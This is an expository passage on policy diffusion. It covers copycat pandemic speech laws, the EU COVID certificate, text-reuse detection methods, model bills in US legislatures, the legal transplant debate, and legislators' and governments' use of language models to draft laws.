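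Elsewhere, the evidence of copying is mostly the order in which countries acted. Wiseman describes a "domino effect" in which Azerbaijan, Uzbekistan and Tajikistan followed Russia between March and July 2020. These governments may well have copied Russia, since their officials tend to know Russian law and many read Russian. But they all already restricted the press and faced the same virus, so the order alone is weak evidence of copying. Some laws clearly differed from the South African model. Bolivia's decree, for example, threatened people who "misinform or cause uncertainty to the population" and did not mention intent to deceive.

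The International Press Institute's deputy director, Scott Griffen, said that no two of the new laws were identical. That rules out complete copies but not borrowed clauses, which appear in the southern African texts. Nobody appears to have compared the texts of all 17 or 18 countries, so the share that borrowed from abroad is unknown. Many governments also had motives that predated the pandemic. Wiseman argues that illiberal leaders had long wanted such powers and used the health crisis to rush them through. A foreign text would have saved those governments some drafting at most.

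### Vaccine certificates

The EU Digital COVID Certificate also spread to many countries, but by a different route. An EU regulation created it in June 2021, and it came into use on 1 July. It recorded that a person had been vaccinated, had tested negative or had recovered from Covid-19. A QR code carried this information along with a digital signature, a string of data that only the issuing authority could produce. Border staff in another country scanned the code and checked the signature against a public key that the issuing country had shared through a common gateway. They did not need access to medical records.

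The regulation also allowed the European Commission to recognise certificates from outside the EU. The certificates had to contain the required data, and EU systems had to be able to read and verify them. Once satisfied, the Commission formally declared a country's certificates equivalent, the country joined the gateway, and EU members treated its certificates like their own. In return, these countries generally accepted EU certificates. Switzerland joined in July 2021, and Turkey and Ukraine in August. By the time the scheme ended, it connected about 50 countries and territories outside the EU.

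The EU's COVID certificate spread through coordination. Each new member applied, passed a technical test and received a formal decision, so there is no need to infer influence from dates. A certificate is useful abroad only if others can read it, which gave each government a reason to adopt the same standard whatever it thought of the policy. Members' domestic laws didn't have to match, so a comparison of legal texts could miss the connection. The certificate's spread counts as diffusion under the broader definition, but not under the narrow one, which covers only uncoordinated influence. There was also some competitive pressure, because countries that depend on European tourists had more to lose by staying out.

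The EU regulation on COVID certificates covered travel between countries and left domestic uses to national law. Israel had introduced a "Green Pass" for places such as gyms and theatres in February 2021. In July, France and Italy announced within two weeks of each other that people would need a pass to eat inside a restaurant. These rules could have spread by imitation, and the certificates that millions of people already carried would have made this easier. But the short gap between the two announcements is weak evidence of imitation, since the same new variant was spreading in both countries. There seems to be no systematic comparison of the texts of these national rules.

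### What lapsed and what stayed

States of emergency became less common after the first wave but did not disappear. International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that promotes democracy, counted as many as 93 in March 2020 and an average of 51 in force after 1 July that year (*Pandemic states of emergency*, 2022). Later waves brought far more infections but no second peak in declarations. The number in force was fairly stable after August 2020, which International IDEA attributes to governments repeatedly renewing their emergencies. Some governments let the first one end and later declared a second, third or fourth.

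Laws on false information had very different outcomes. The table's Serbian entry comes from Radu, and the Namibian entry comes from an annotated copy of the Government of Namibia's *State of Emergency* regulations, which is marked as expired. The other entries come from Wiseman.

| Country | Measure in 2020 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Serbia | Only central authorities could release information on the virus | Withdrawn within days |
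| Bolivia | Prison for spreading information that caused uncertainty | Repealed in May 2020 |
| Philippines | Emergency power to prosecute people for false reports | Expired |
| Namibia | Offence in the emergency regulations | Expired |
| Algeria | Offence of spreading "false news" that threatens security or unity | Written into the penal code |
| Tajikistan | Fines for "untruthful" information about the virus | Written into the administrative code |

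How long a measure lasts depends largely on its legal form. Regulations that depend on an emergency end with it. Botswana's *Emergency Powers (COVID-19) Regulations, 2020*, for instance, applied only while the emergency proclamation lasted. But an amendment to a criminal code stays in force until it is repealed, and a government that finds it useful has no reason to repeal it. International IDEA warned in 2022 that speech laws from the pandemic in countries such as Azerbaijan, Hungary and Russia could be used against critics long afterwards.

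Bjørnskov and Voigt recommend strict time limits on emergencies, and a rule that any law passed during one should expire with it unless parliament passes it again by the normal procedure. The EU certificate worked roughly this way. Its regulation was due to expire after a year, legislators extended it once, and it ended on 30 June 2023, when the WHO took over the technology for a global network of health certificates. As the repeated renewals of national emergencies showed, an expiry date does little if the government can extend the measure without serious debate.

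### Haste and scrutiny

Houlihan and Underwood's review of how countries used emergency law, *Emergency Law Responses and the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), found that some governments drafted new legislation hastily and badly, while others relied on old emergency laws that were too broad. Courts and parliaments in democracies generally carried out their formal oversight role, but oversight was often missing or ineffective in authoritarian states and in democracies that were already weakening. Even effective oversight was slow, and parliamentary inquiries often came after the measures had ended.

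Some governments avoided scrutiny altogether. Serbia's government banned gatherings of more than 100 people four days before declaring an emergency. It then argued that the ban prevented parliament from meeting, so parliament did not give the emergency the confirmation that the constitution required. The government could have exempted parliament, as Botswana did with the National Assembly when it banned gatherings of more than two people. Botswana also made its regulations subject to the Assembly's approval.

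CNTI (2024), a study by a research centre on news and technology, found that most "fake news" laws that governments passed or considered between 2020 and 2023 reduced protection for an independent press. Vague wording is a common cause. It is also easy to copy, because a clause that doesn't define "false" doesn't need to be adapted to a new country's institutions.

Haste may also have led governments to break their own constitutions. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and judged 115 of them unlawful, about one in seven. Autocracies broke the law more often than democracies. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found the opposite for the pandemic, when unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies. They were also more likely in countries with a stronger rule of law and in those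 whose constitutions gave governments more freedom in an emergency. One possible reason is that democracies adopted the same drastic measures as other countries but had more legal limits to break. That would fit the warning that emergency measures written for one constitution work badly under another, but nobody seems to have tested whether the governments that followed their neighbours were the ones that broke the law.

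## How copied legal text is detected, and how copied laws perform

A reader can tell that the southern African regulations on false information share a source by comparing them side by side. Hundreds of thousands of bills are too many to compare this way, so researchers use software to measure text reuse, the wording that two legal documents have in common. Each way of measuring it misses different kinds of change, so two laws can look copied under one method and unrelated under another.

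### Measuring the overlap between two clauses

Suppose two countries pass rules on children's data:

- Country A: "The operator must delete a child's data within ten days of a request."
- Country B: "The operator must delete a child's data within thirty days of a written request."

One method lists every run of three consecutive words in each clause and counts the runs that appear in both. A's clause has 11 runs, B's has 12, and they share 7. Together they contain 16 different runs (11 + 12 − 7), so the overlap is 7/16, or 0.44. Changing "ten" to "thirty" changes three runs, because the word belongs to three of them.

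The result depends heavily on the length of the run. Short runs such as "in accordance with" appear in unrelated laws. Long runs rarely match by chance, but small edits break them. Clauses A and B are plainly related, but their longest shared run is eight words, so a search for ten-word runs finds nothing.

A second method ignores word order and compares how often each word appears. Its usual measure is cosine similarity:

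similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ is the number of times word i appears in the first text, and bᵢ is the number of times it appears in the second. A score of 1 means the texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 means they have no words in common. For A and B, the top of the fraction is 14 (ten words that appear once in each clause, plus 2 × 2 for "a"). The bottom is √15 × √16, or about 15.5, so the similarity is 0.90. The measure ignores word order, which is useful when drafters have moved passages around, but it would also give a score of 1 to the pair "the state may fine the company" and "the company may fine the state".

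Local alignment keeps the order of the words and tolerates small edits. It finds the pair of passages that match best by adding points for each matching word and subtracting points for each mismatch or gap. If a match adds 2 points and a mismatch or skipped word subtracts 1, A and B score 22, from 12 matches, one mismatch ("ten" against "thirty") and one skipped word ("written"). An exact copy of A would score 26.

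The standard version, the Smith-Waterman algorithm, comes from molecular biology, where it matches genetic sequences. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, applied it to about 500,000 bills from American state legislatures. Comparing every pair of bills would have required about 125 billion comparisons, so they first used a search engine to pick the 500 bills most similar to each one. They checked the results against other evidence and found that bills from ideologically similar sponsors shared more text, as did bills that a national association of legislatures had classed as covering the same policy.

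All of these methods have trouble with boilerplate, the procedural wording that legislatures put in every bill. A shared phrase such as "is amended by adding a new section" shows only that both bills amend something. For this reason, Kim, Griggs and colleagues removed about one in seven subsections from their collection of US congressional bills (*Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills*, 2021).

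Reworded copies are harder to detect. Suppose country C adopts A's rule but rewords it as "Service providers shall erase information about minors no later than ten days after someone asks." This shares only the words "ten" and "days" with A's version.

| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Three-word runs in common | 7 of 16 | 0 of 24 |
| Ten-word runs in common | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity of word counts | 0.90 | 0.13 |
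| Local alignment (exact copy of A = 26) | 22 | 4 |

The search for ten-word runs finds no matches in either pair, and B scores closer to A than C does on the other three measures. But C sets the same deadline as A, while B gives companies three times as long.

Methods that compare meaning are designed to catch cases like C. A language model turns each clause into a long list of numbers, and it is trained so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers then compare the lists, often with the same cosine formula. Kim and colleagues trained models to sort pairs of subsections into five levels, from unrelated to identical, using 4,721 pairs that people had labelled. In one of their examples, two clauses require a map of a wilderness area to go to the same two congressional committees. The clauses name the committees in opposite order and differ in wording throughout, which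 would make the match hard to detect by alignment.

Methods that compare meaning can miss small changes in wording that matter in law. Kim and colleagues give the example of "tax credit" and "tax exemption", which seem nearly the same to a layperson but are different policies. These methods might also miss a deadline changed from ten days to thirty. The more rewording a method tolerates, the weaker its evidence of copying, because two governments that separately decide to make companies delete children's data within ten days will write clauses that mean the same thing. Shared wording is better evidence, but a drafter can remove it by rewording the text, which a language model can now do in seconds.

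### Why shared text does not show who copied whom

These scores are the same whichever text comes first, so they can't be used to tell which text copied the other. Researchers usually assume that the later law copied the earlier one, but bills circulate long before they pass, so the second government to pass a law may have drafted it first.

Two laws may also match because they have a common source. The National Press Foundation's *How to Report on “Copycat Legislation,” from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* notes that most American bills on opioids contain the same standard definition, so two of them can match even if neither sponsor has seen the other's bill. If an interest group sends a model bill to twenty legislatures, the resulting laws will look as though the states had copied one another.

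A bill that closely matches a model bill may have been introduced before the model was published. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a study by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, compared bills on artificial intelligence with a model bill published by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an advocacy group. They found four closely matching bills from 2023, but the Lawyers' Committee did not release its model until December of that year. The Lawyers' Committee may have borrowed from some of those bills, or all the texts may have drawn on an older one. The researchers analysed only the latest version of each bill, so legislators may also have amended the bills later to match the model.

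Mistakes are better evidence of which country copied the other. Venezuela's list of tax havens referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature, which made it clear that Venezuela had copied Mexico. Most borrowed laws contain no such mistake, so researchers need other evidence, such as drafters' files, interviews or an acknowledgement in the text.

### Which legislatures copy, and why

Copying saves time, and some legislatures have much less time than others. Some American state legislatures meet for a few months every two years and have few staff, while others sit all year and have research offices and personal aides. Political scientists call the second kind more professional.

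Jansa, Hansen and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, tested whether less professional legislatures copy more. They collected the texts of nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread among US states between 1982 and 2014. They scored each law by its highest cosine similarity to any earlier law on the same policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Only states that adopt a policy produce a text to compare, and they may differ from states that don't. The researchers therefore used a two-stage model that first estimates whether a state adopts the policy and then how closely its law resembles an earlier one.

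Less professional legislatures copied more. The model predicts that a law from New Hampshire, which has the least professional legislature, would score about 21 points higher than one from California, which has the most professional. With a second index of professionalism, the predicted gap is 14 points. Oklahoma's 2011 "stand your ground" law, which extends the right to use deadly force in self-defence, scored 88 against Florida's 2005 version. Both gaps are larger than the difference between that score and an exact copy's.

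Staff seem to matter most. Another $100,000 of staff spending per legislator was associated with a score about 4 points lower, after the researchers accounted for legislators' pay and the length of sessions. Neither pay nor session length had a detectable effect in that analysis. When the researchers used a method that makes weaker assumptions about the data, the staff estimate stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant. The evidence linking copying to professionalism as a whole is therefore stronger than the evidence linking it to staff. The link with professionalism also resembles the finding from the pandemic that countries with weaker institutions relied more on their neighbours' example.

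In *Complexity, Resources and Text Borrowing in State Legislatures*, Hansen and Jansa (2021) extended the analysis to 18 policies and found that low-resource legislatures reworked complex policies at about the same rate as high-resource ones. Low-resource legislatures copied more on average because they copied simple laws more. That may be a sensible use of limited time, since a simple law probably has fewer parts that could clash with existing rules.

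Legislators also have reasons to copy besides lack of time. American state laws must comply with the federal constitution, and the London School of Economics (LSE, 2016) points out that wording borrowed from another state can help a law survive a court challenge. Uniform rules are also easier for people and companies that operate in several states. Legislators gave the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, a less reassuring reason, which was that companies and interest groups had more time than they did to study what a bill would do.

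### Model bills from interest groups

Interest groups write model bills to take advantage of this shortage of time. The best-known supplier is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), whose members are conservative legislators and companies. Jansa and Garrett (2015), in *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues*, found an Oklahoma law with a cosine similarity of 0.948 to ALEC's model. In the later study of 12 policies, laws scored about 9 points higher when a model bill existed. Less professional legislatures copied more whether or not there was a model bill, so model bills don't explain the link.

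In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published the largest count of model bills in American legislatures. The two newspapers compared known models with nearly a million bills from all 50 states and Congress over eight years, which took the equivalent of 150 computers running for months. They found at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from a model, about 1 per cent of the total. More than 2,100 of these became law. The investigation gives no success rate for other bills, so it doesn't show that copying helped these bills pass.

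The count includes only near-verbatim copies of models that the journalists already had, so it misses bills that reworded a model's idea or copied a model that its author kept private. The Center for Public Integrity separately searched for identical phrases, found tens of thousands of bills with wording in common, and traced the origins of a few dozen. The true number of bills with borrowed text must be far higher than 10,000, but some of the shared phrases were probably standard wording.

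Legislators may know little about the copied bills they sponsor. The journalists interviewed more than 50 sponsors, and about half knew they had put their names to a model bill. Another 20 said they didn't know the source or that they had written at least part of the text. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania legislator, had signed on to 72 copied bills, often after reading only a short memo, because members there invite co-sponsors without circulating the full text. He said he would reconsider his support for two of them. Legislative counsel also copy text. The director of Pennsylvania's drafting office said the office often takes text directly from models and lets the legislator decide whether to use it.

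Some model bills don't serve companies, such as those that require sex offenders to register or make it easier for soldiers to vote. But titles can mislead, and a busy legislator is unlikely to notice. The Asbestos Transparency Act, which ALEC promoted, made it harder for people with asbestos diseases to sue companies quickly. Legislators introduced it in at least 32 states, and 12 states passed it.

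Researchers disagree about which legislators use model bills. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist interviewed for the investigation, found that less experienced legislators were more likely to use them, because they know their general politics but not how to turn them into legislation. Mary Kroeger, whose work appears in the LSE version of Jansa and Garrett's article, found that ALEC's bills came from more experienced and better-resourced legislators. Both could be right if newcomers rely on models for ideas while experienced members are better placed to introduce bills. The studies' different detection methods could also explain the difference.

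Model bills account for a small share of proposals on artificial intelligence. Pham and colleagues compared 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, from January 2023 to April 2025, with three models: the Lawyers' Committee's, one from ALEC and one that the software company Workday had reportedly promoted. They counted a bill as highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences, each with ten or more words, had a close match in the bill. Twelve bills were highly similar to the Lawyers' Committee's model, nine to Workday's and four to ALEC's. In total, at most 25 bills, or 1.4 per cent, were highly similar to any of the three.

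The figure depends on the threshold. Journalists had earlier linked six state bills to Workday's model, but one of them, from Connecticut, fell below the researchers' threshold. The software also found a matching bill in Oklahoma that the journalists had missed. For 245 long bills, the researchers kept only the passages around their keywords, on average less than a quarter of the text, so they would have missed copied clauses elsewhere in those bills. They tested only three models, and many bills may contain text copied from other bills, which the study did not count.

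### Shared wording in school guidance on AI

The most recent study of this kind looks at official guidance, which can spread faster than legislation because no parliament has to vote on it. In *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected the advice on AI that education departments in 35 American states and Puerto Rico had issued to schools by August 2026. They found no significant link between the content of the documents and local conditions such as how rural a state is, how much it spends on each pupil or which party controls its legislature. The one exception was that states whose guidance discussed the effect of AI on Indigenous communities had more Indigenous pupils.

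The documents had sources in common, and 28 of the 36 cited TeachAI, a non-profit initiative that publishes a template for such guidance. Wyoming reproduced TeachAI's text word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. The researchers compared all the documents and found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases and 88 nearly identical sentences. The phrase count makes the amount of shared text seem larger than it is, because the phrases overlap. A copied passage of 109 words, for example, contains 100 ten-word phrases.

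The researchers acknowledge that the matches don't show who copied whom, so they also read the citations. Twenty-one of the 36 documents cited guidance or other material from another state. There were 61 such citations, mostly to early publishers such as Oregon, Washington and North Carolina. States acknowledged taking something specific in only 8 of them. Wisconsin, for example, presented material as "borrowed from" Washington. The other 53 listed another state's work as a reference or resource.

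The states' documents look alike partly because the states read one another's, and partly because they turned to the same non-profit groups and federal privacy laws. States in the same region were no more similar in their sources than states far apart, though a researcher with only a list of publication dates could easily have concluded that states were copying their neighbours. One of the study's lead authors helped write Washington's guidance, so he has inside knowledge but also an interest in its influence. Eleven of the 36 documents include a disclosure that their writers used AI tools, but the study doesn't compare copying in those documents with copying in the rest.

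### The shortage of comparisons between countries

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, where the 50 legislatures write mostly in one language and publish their bills online. Few studies have compared the wording of national laws on a large scale.

Language is the most obvious obstacle to detecting copying between countries. Methods that match word sequences or align passages work only when both texts are in the same language, and translating a law into English involves choices that create or remove matches. Pham and colleagues had to exclude Puerto Rico's bills because they were in Spanish and had no official translation. Models that compare meaning across languages could help, but they would have trouble telling copying from independent agreement.

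A rule that one country puts in a single statute may be spread across a civil code, a decree and an agency's regulations in another. Drafting traditions also differ, so a faithful borrowing may have to change its wording to fit. Low overlap between two countries' laws is therefore weak evidence that neither borrowed from the other. Parliaments also publish in many formats, which makes their laws harder to access. Even within the United States, Pham and colleagues call for common standards to make bills easier for software to read.

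International treaties avoid some of these difficulties, because many exist in English and have a similar structure. The political scientists Todd Allee and Manfred Elsig compared several hundred trade agreements and found that most took the majority of their text word for word from an earlier one. At least 100 took 80 per cent or more from a single treaty. Copying was most common among governments with little drafting capacity, much as in the American states, and among powerful countries that wanted to spread their own rules. These figures overstate diffusion, however, because a country that reuses its own last treaty is not copying another country.

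### Whether laws can be transplanted at all

Text matching can show that two countries' statutes use the same wording. Legal scholars have long disputed whether the countries then have the same law. They call a rule that one legal system takes from another a legal transplant.

Alan Watson, a Scottish legal historian, popularized the term in his 1974 book *Legal Transplants*. He argued that borrowing is the main source of legal change, and that rules move easily between societies that have little else in common. His main evidence was Roman law, which worked for European countries that adopted it many centuries after Roman society had disappeared. Watson concluded that law depends much less on social conditions than most scholars assumed, and that lawyers borrow largely because a respected foreign rule gives their own work authority.

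Pierre Legrand, a comparative lawyer, replied in 1997 with an article titled *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'*. In his view, a rule consists of its words and the meaning that judges, lawyers and citizens give them, and this meaning comes from a legal culture that doesn't transfer with the text. He argued that when a country copies a foreign text, its lawyers read it through their own habits and assumptions, which makes it a different rule that looks the same.

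Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a rule. Watson accepted that a transplanted rule could have different effects in its new legal system, but still called it a transplant because the words and the basic idea had moved. Legrand required the meaning to move as well, which makes a successful transplant almost impossible by definition. The dispute can be tested only if it is reframed as whether borrowed laws achieve less than home-grown ones.

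The German legal scholar Gunther Teubner offered a third account, using the example of "good faith". A European directive brought this principle, familiar in German contract law, into British consumer law in the 1990s. Teubner called it a legal irritant. He expected that it would force British lawyers to adjust surrounding rules and would itself change in the process, rather than be absorbed unchanged or remain meaningless.

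Linder and colleagues similarly concede that states that enact identical texts will still end up with different policies, because the officials who carry them out have discretion and work under different courts. Their measure, text reuse, therefore captures what a legislature intended to adopt, and researchers have to study performance separately.

### The transplant effect

In a 2003 article, the economists Daniel Berkowitz and Jean-François Richard and the legal scholar Katharina Pistor ran a statistical test across 49 countries to find out why legal institutions work well in some and badly in others. The leading explanation at the time was legal family, meaning whether a country's law descended from English, French, German or Scandinavian models.

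They first built an index of how well law works in practice, which they called legality. It combines five ratings of each country, mostly by business-risk analysts in the 1980s and 1990s, on a scale from 0 to 10:

legality = 0.38 × efficient courts + 0.58 × rule of law + 0.50 × absence of corruption + 0.35 × safety from expropriation + 0.38 × safety from broken government contracts

The weights come from a statistical procedure that finds the combination that best captures what the five ratings have in common. A country with full marks on all five would score about 21.9.

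They then divided the countries into those that had largely developed their own formal law and those that had received it from abroad, often in the nineteenth century or under colonial rule. In the second group, they looked for two signs that a country had been receptive. Either it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions, as Japan did when its drafters weighed French and German models in the 1890s, or its people already knew the law's basic principles, as British settlers in Australia did.

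Countries that received foreign law without either advantage had weaker legality than the rest. The way a country received its law also predicted legality better than the legal family the law came from, and the effect of legal family did not hold up under other measures of legality. Countries with stronger legality were richer, so the researchers concluded that a badly received transplant holds back development indirectly, by weakening legal institutions. They called this the transplant effect.

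The study supports the idea that adaptation matters, but 49 countries is a small sample for separating its effect from the rest of their history. Where British settlers brought law they already knew, they also brought capital, schools and a share in government, any of which could have strengthened the courts. Conquered countries that had foreign codes forced on them suffered in other ways too. The researchers also had to judge whether each country had adapted its law, and the country's later success could have influenced that judgement. The result is about whole legal systems, and a single borrowed statute in a country with working courts may do much better.

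### Form without function

A transplanted law can fail while looking like a success. The development researchers Lant Pritchett, Matt Andrews and Michael Woolcock call this isomorphic mimicry, by analogy with harmless snakes that have the stripes of venomous ones. A government that passes a modern procurement law or sets up an anti-corruption agency can look like a capable state without being able to do what such states do. Donors and foreign investors can easily check that the law or agency exists and may reward the government for it, which gives governments a practical motive for emulation. Oklahoma's civil rights commission, with its budget of $2,500, was a small American example of this mimicry.

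A copied law can also begin to work years after it is adopted. In 1950, during the Allied occupation, Japan added to its company law a duty of loyalty that American law imposes on directors. The legal scholars Hideki Kanda and Curtis Milhaupt found that Japanese courts did not apply it as a separate rule for almost forty years, so researchers assessing the law in 1975 would have judged it a failure. One explanation for the delay is that the banks that lent to large companies already supervised their managers. Courts began to use the duty in the late 1980s.

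The Policy & Politics paper *Successful policy transfer and public sector reform in developing countries* reports that early studies expected reforms such as performance targets and citizens' charters to succeed if governments adopted them whole, while recent research finds local adaptation essential. These management reforms depend on the habits of large organisations, so a legal rule that a court can apply directly may need less adaptation.

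### Copied and adapted laws in the American states

Copying has produced flawed bills in American states. Jansa and colleagues describe a Missouri bill that referred to the wrong federal statute, an error legislators had copied from an ALEC model. The governor vetoed it. Indiana's Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 2015 combined a provision that treated companies as people, which South Carolina had passed earlier, with one that let people plead religious freedom in disputes that did not involve the government, which Texas had passed. Together, they gave businesses enough leeway to discriminate legally against gay and transgender customers, and Indiana's legislature quickly had to amend the law.

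Indiana had borrowed more carefully in 2000, when it passed a safe haven law, which allows a parent to hand over an unwanted baby without being prosecuted. Much of the text came directly from a law Texas had passed the year before, but Indiana set a lower age limit of about 30 days, judged by the infant's appearance, and added protection for the identity of the person leaving the child. The two laws score 71 out of 100 for similarity, compared with an average of 59 for safe haven laws. A high score can therefore go with deliberate adaptation, although the study did not measure whether Indiana's changes saved more infants.

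Robert Dorrell and Joshua Jansa measured the results of copied laws, as Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022) reports. They chose three policies that nearly every state had adopted: laws against bullying in schools, bans on vaping by young people and a model law to encourage organ donation. They estimated how much of each state's text came from other states, then compared these estimates with health surveys of young people and the number of registered organ donors.

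Copied laws were about 12 per cent less successful than tailored ones. If a tailored law would have kept 1,000 teenagers from vaping, a copied one would have kept about 880 from doing so. Jansa stressed that a copied law was still better than none, so the study supports adapting borrowed laws rather than avoiding them.

The study doesn't establish why copied laws did worse. Jansa's explanation is that negotiating a bill brings in the people who will have to apply it. They notice problems early, adjust the language and have more reason to make the law work. A legislature that pastes in a finished text skips this. If that is right, rewording a copied bill without negotiating it would do little to improve its results, because the benefit comes from the discussion.

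The 12 per cent figure may partly reflect low state capacity. States with small legislative staffs copy more, and they may also have smaller health and education departments, so their laws might have achieved less even if their legislators had written every word themselves. In that case, the loss caused by copying itself would be below 12 per cent. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare copied and tailored laws that the same agencies carry out. Three policies in one country are too few for that, and there seems to be no equivalent study of statutes copied between countries.

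## How governments and legislators use language models to draft laws

American legislatures with few staff copy more legislation than well-staffed ones, partly because they lack the time to draft their own. Language models can do some of the reading and writing. A government may build a model into an official system with its own database of laws, or a legislator may type a question into ChatGPT. Governments have announced a lot about their official systems but published few results. Legislators' own use of chatbots is harder to track, but reporters and surveys have documented some of it, and in 2026 researchers looked for signs of it in official documents.

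### From a foreign law to a domestic bill

A legislator in a small country might want companies to delete a child's data on request, as the imaginary Country A requires them to do within ten days. She could use a language model at five points in the process.

A legislator can ask a language model which countries have a particular rule. The tool returns a list of laws with a sentence or two about each, and with links if it can search the web. She or a researcher then checks the list by opening each law. *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern* (Hult, 2026) describes a case from South Dakota. Amber Hulse, a state senator, had two days to find out which other states require people to contact the authorities when someone threatens suicide. She used AI summaries to work out where to look, and a colleague used her research to amend his bill, which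 later failed. Opening the links exposes laws that the chatbot invented, but not laws that it left out.

Monique Priestley, a member of Vermont's House of Representatives, used chatbots to look at how other states protect the personal data they hold. This led her to California's law, according to McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* She then contacted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and introduced a bill modelled on California's. The chatbots helped her notice the law, the step that adoption records document least. She might have found the same law by asking the foundation first, so the case doesn't prove that Vermont would have had no such bill without the chatbots.

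Next, the legislator has to understand the laws on her list. The tool receives the full text of each one and returns a translation, a summary or a table of differences. Someone who reads both languages and knows both legal systems should check the result, but a person who needs a translation usually can't judge it. Most of the documented cases avoid this problem because they involve a single language. Priestley has a chatbot reduce long bills to a few sentences for colleagues whose support she wants. Startland News' *Kansas lawmakers tasking AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026) reports that legislators in Kansas also use chatbots for summaries. Albania is an exception because it uses AI to align its law with EU standards, according to IE University's *THE BRIEF #010 AI to draft legislation?*.

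For a first draft, she gives the tool the foreign clause she prefers, her instructions and ideally a few recent domestic bills that show the local style. It returns a complete bill, perhaps one that keeps A's ten-day deadline but exempts small companies. She checks that the text does what she wants, and legislative counsel check that it works as law.

The draft also has to fit the laws already in force. The tool receives the draft and the statutes it touches, and returns a list of conflicts with suggested changes for counsel to review. A country's whole body of law is generally too long to paste into a chatbot, so a person has to choose the relevant statutes or software has to search a database for them. Suppose an existing consumer act gives companies thirty days to answer any request about personal data, and the draft sets a different deadline. If the tool isn't given that act, it may well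 miss the conflict.

When South Dakota representative John Hughes proposed a bill on a new class of taxable property, his colleague Kent Roe ran the draft through Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make it fit the state's property tax rules. Hughes told a committee that he was "astounded" by the result, but the committee rejected the bill the same morning. Roe runs all his drafts through Grok. He checks its answers by asking the same question ten times and trusts the result if nine answers are similar. This catches random mistakes but not systematic ones, because all ten answers come from the same model and can repeat the same error.

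The last step is to check references and definitions. The tool receives the finished bill and the drafting office's rules and returns a list of possible errors, and counsel decide which ones matter. The tool might find a reference to a section that doesn't exist, or two clauses that define a child differently, one as anyone under 16 and the other as anyone under 18. Ordinary software can check the section numbers, but inconsistent definitions are harder to find without a tool that can process meaning.

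In South Dakota, the Legislative Research Council's legal staff review every proposal before it joins the session's list of bills. John McCullough, who heads the council, doubts that any AI tool can reliably find conflicts with existing law. A chatbot once cited a South Dakota law to him that did not exist, then attributed it to North Dakota, which had no such law either. But some text could reach a vote without such review. Priestley says policy staff worry that a lobbyist could write an amendment with a chatbot and hand it directly to a committee chair, though she knows of no case of this happening.

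### Official systems

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the most ambitious plan. In April 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a Regulatory Intelligence Office. In *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, the security researcher Schneier quotes the promise that AI would "accelerate the issuance of legislation by up to 70%". In May, UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025), a page on the government's legal portal, said officials expected the legislative cycle to shrink from months to weeks.

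The 70 per cent figure is a target, and its meaning is unclear. If a law now takes ten months, cutting that time by 70 per cent would leave three months. Speeding up the work by 70 per cent, so that officials do 1.7 times as much each month, would leave almost six. "Up to" also makes the figure a maximum, which one short amendment could reach while most laws took as long as before.

Nineteen months after the announcement, the system was still in development. In a November 2026 speech reported in Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026), Maryam Al Hammadi, secretary-general of the UAE cabinet, repeated the 70 per cent target and said the government aimed to give federal and local bodies access in 2027. She said the system would link laws to court rulings, public services and public opinion, and follow changes around the world as they happen. It would also identify gaps in the law, propose drafts for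 specialists to review and measure the effects of laws once they were in force.

If the software works as described, it would automatically and continuously find foreign laws for a whole government, which could greatly increase the number of foreign examples that officials see. But Al Hammadi's account doesn't show how much weight the software would give to another country's law, or whether reviewers would be told where a draft's wording came from.

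On paper, the government has put clear limits on the system. UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) describes AI as an assistant to legislators, with people making the decision at every critical point. The white paper, which the cabinet office wrote with the technology company Presight and the consultancy PwC, also ranks coherent and clear legislation above "faster law", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*. That priority fits awkwardly with a target expressed only as speed.

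UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) records that the UAE had already updated 90 per cent of its federal legislation before the system existed. Its lawyers could therefore work fast without the system, and any later measurement of its speed will need to take this into account. The white paper also invites other countries to cooperate on this way of making law, so the drafting system itself could spread between governments, whether or not they copy the laws it helps to write.

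New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, ran a six-month programme with five companies to test five uses of AI, according to Catalyst's *NZ Parliamentary Counsel Office explores legislative drafting with AI*, an account by one of the companies. One test concerned explanatory notes, the short summaries attached to a bill that explain what each clause is for. These notes are laborious to write for bills that amend existing laws, because the drafter must look up the original law to explain each change. For example, a clause might simply replace "30" with "10" in section 12. Apolitical's *New Zealand testing whether AI can draft plain language summaries* says the trial tested whether a language model could write a workable first draft of the notes for a drafter to review.

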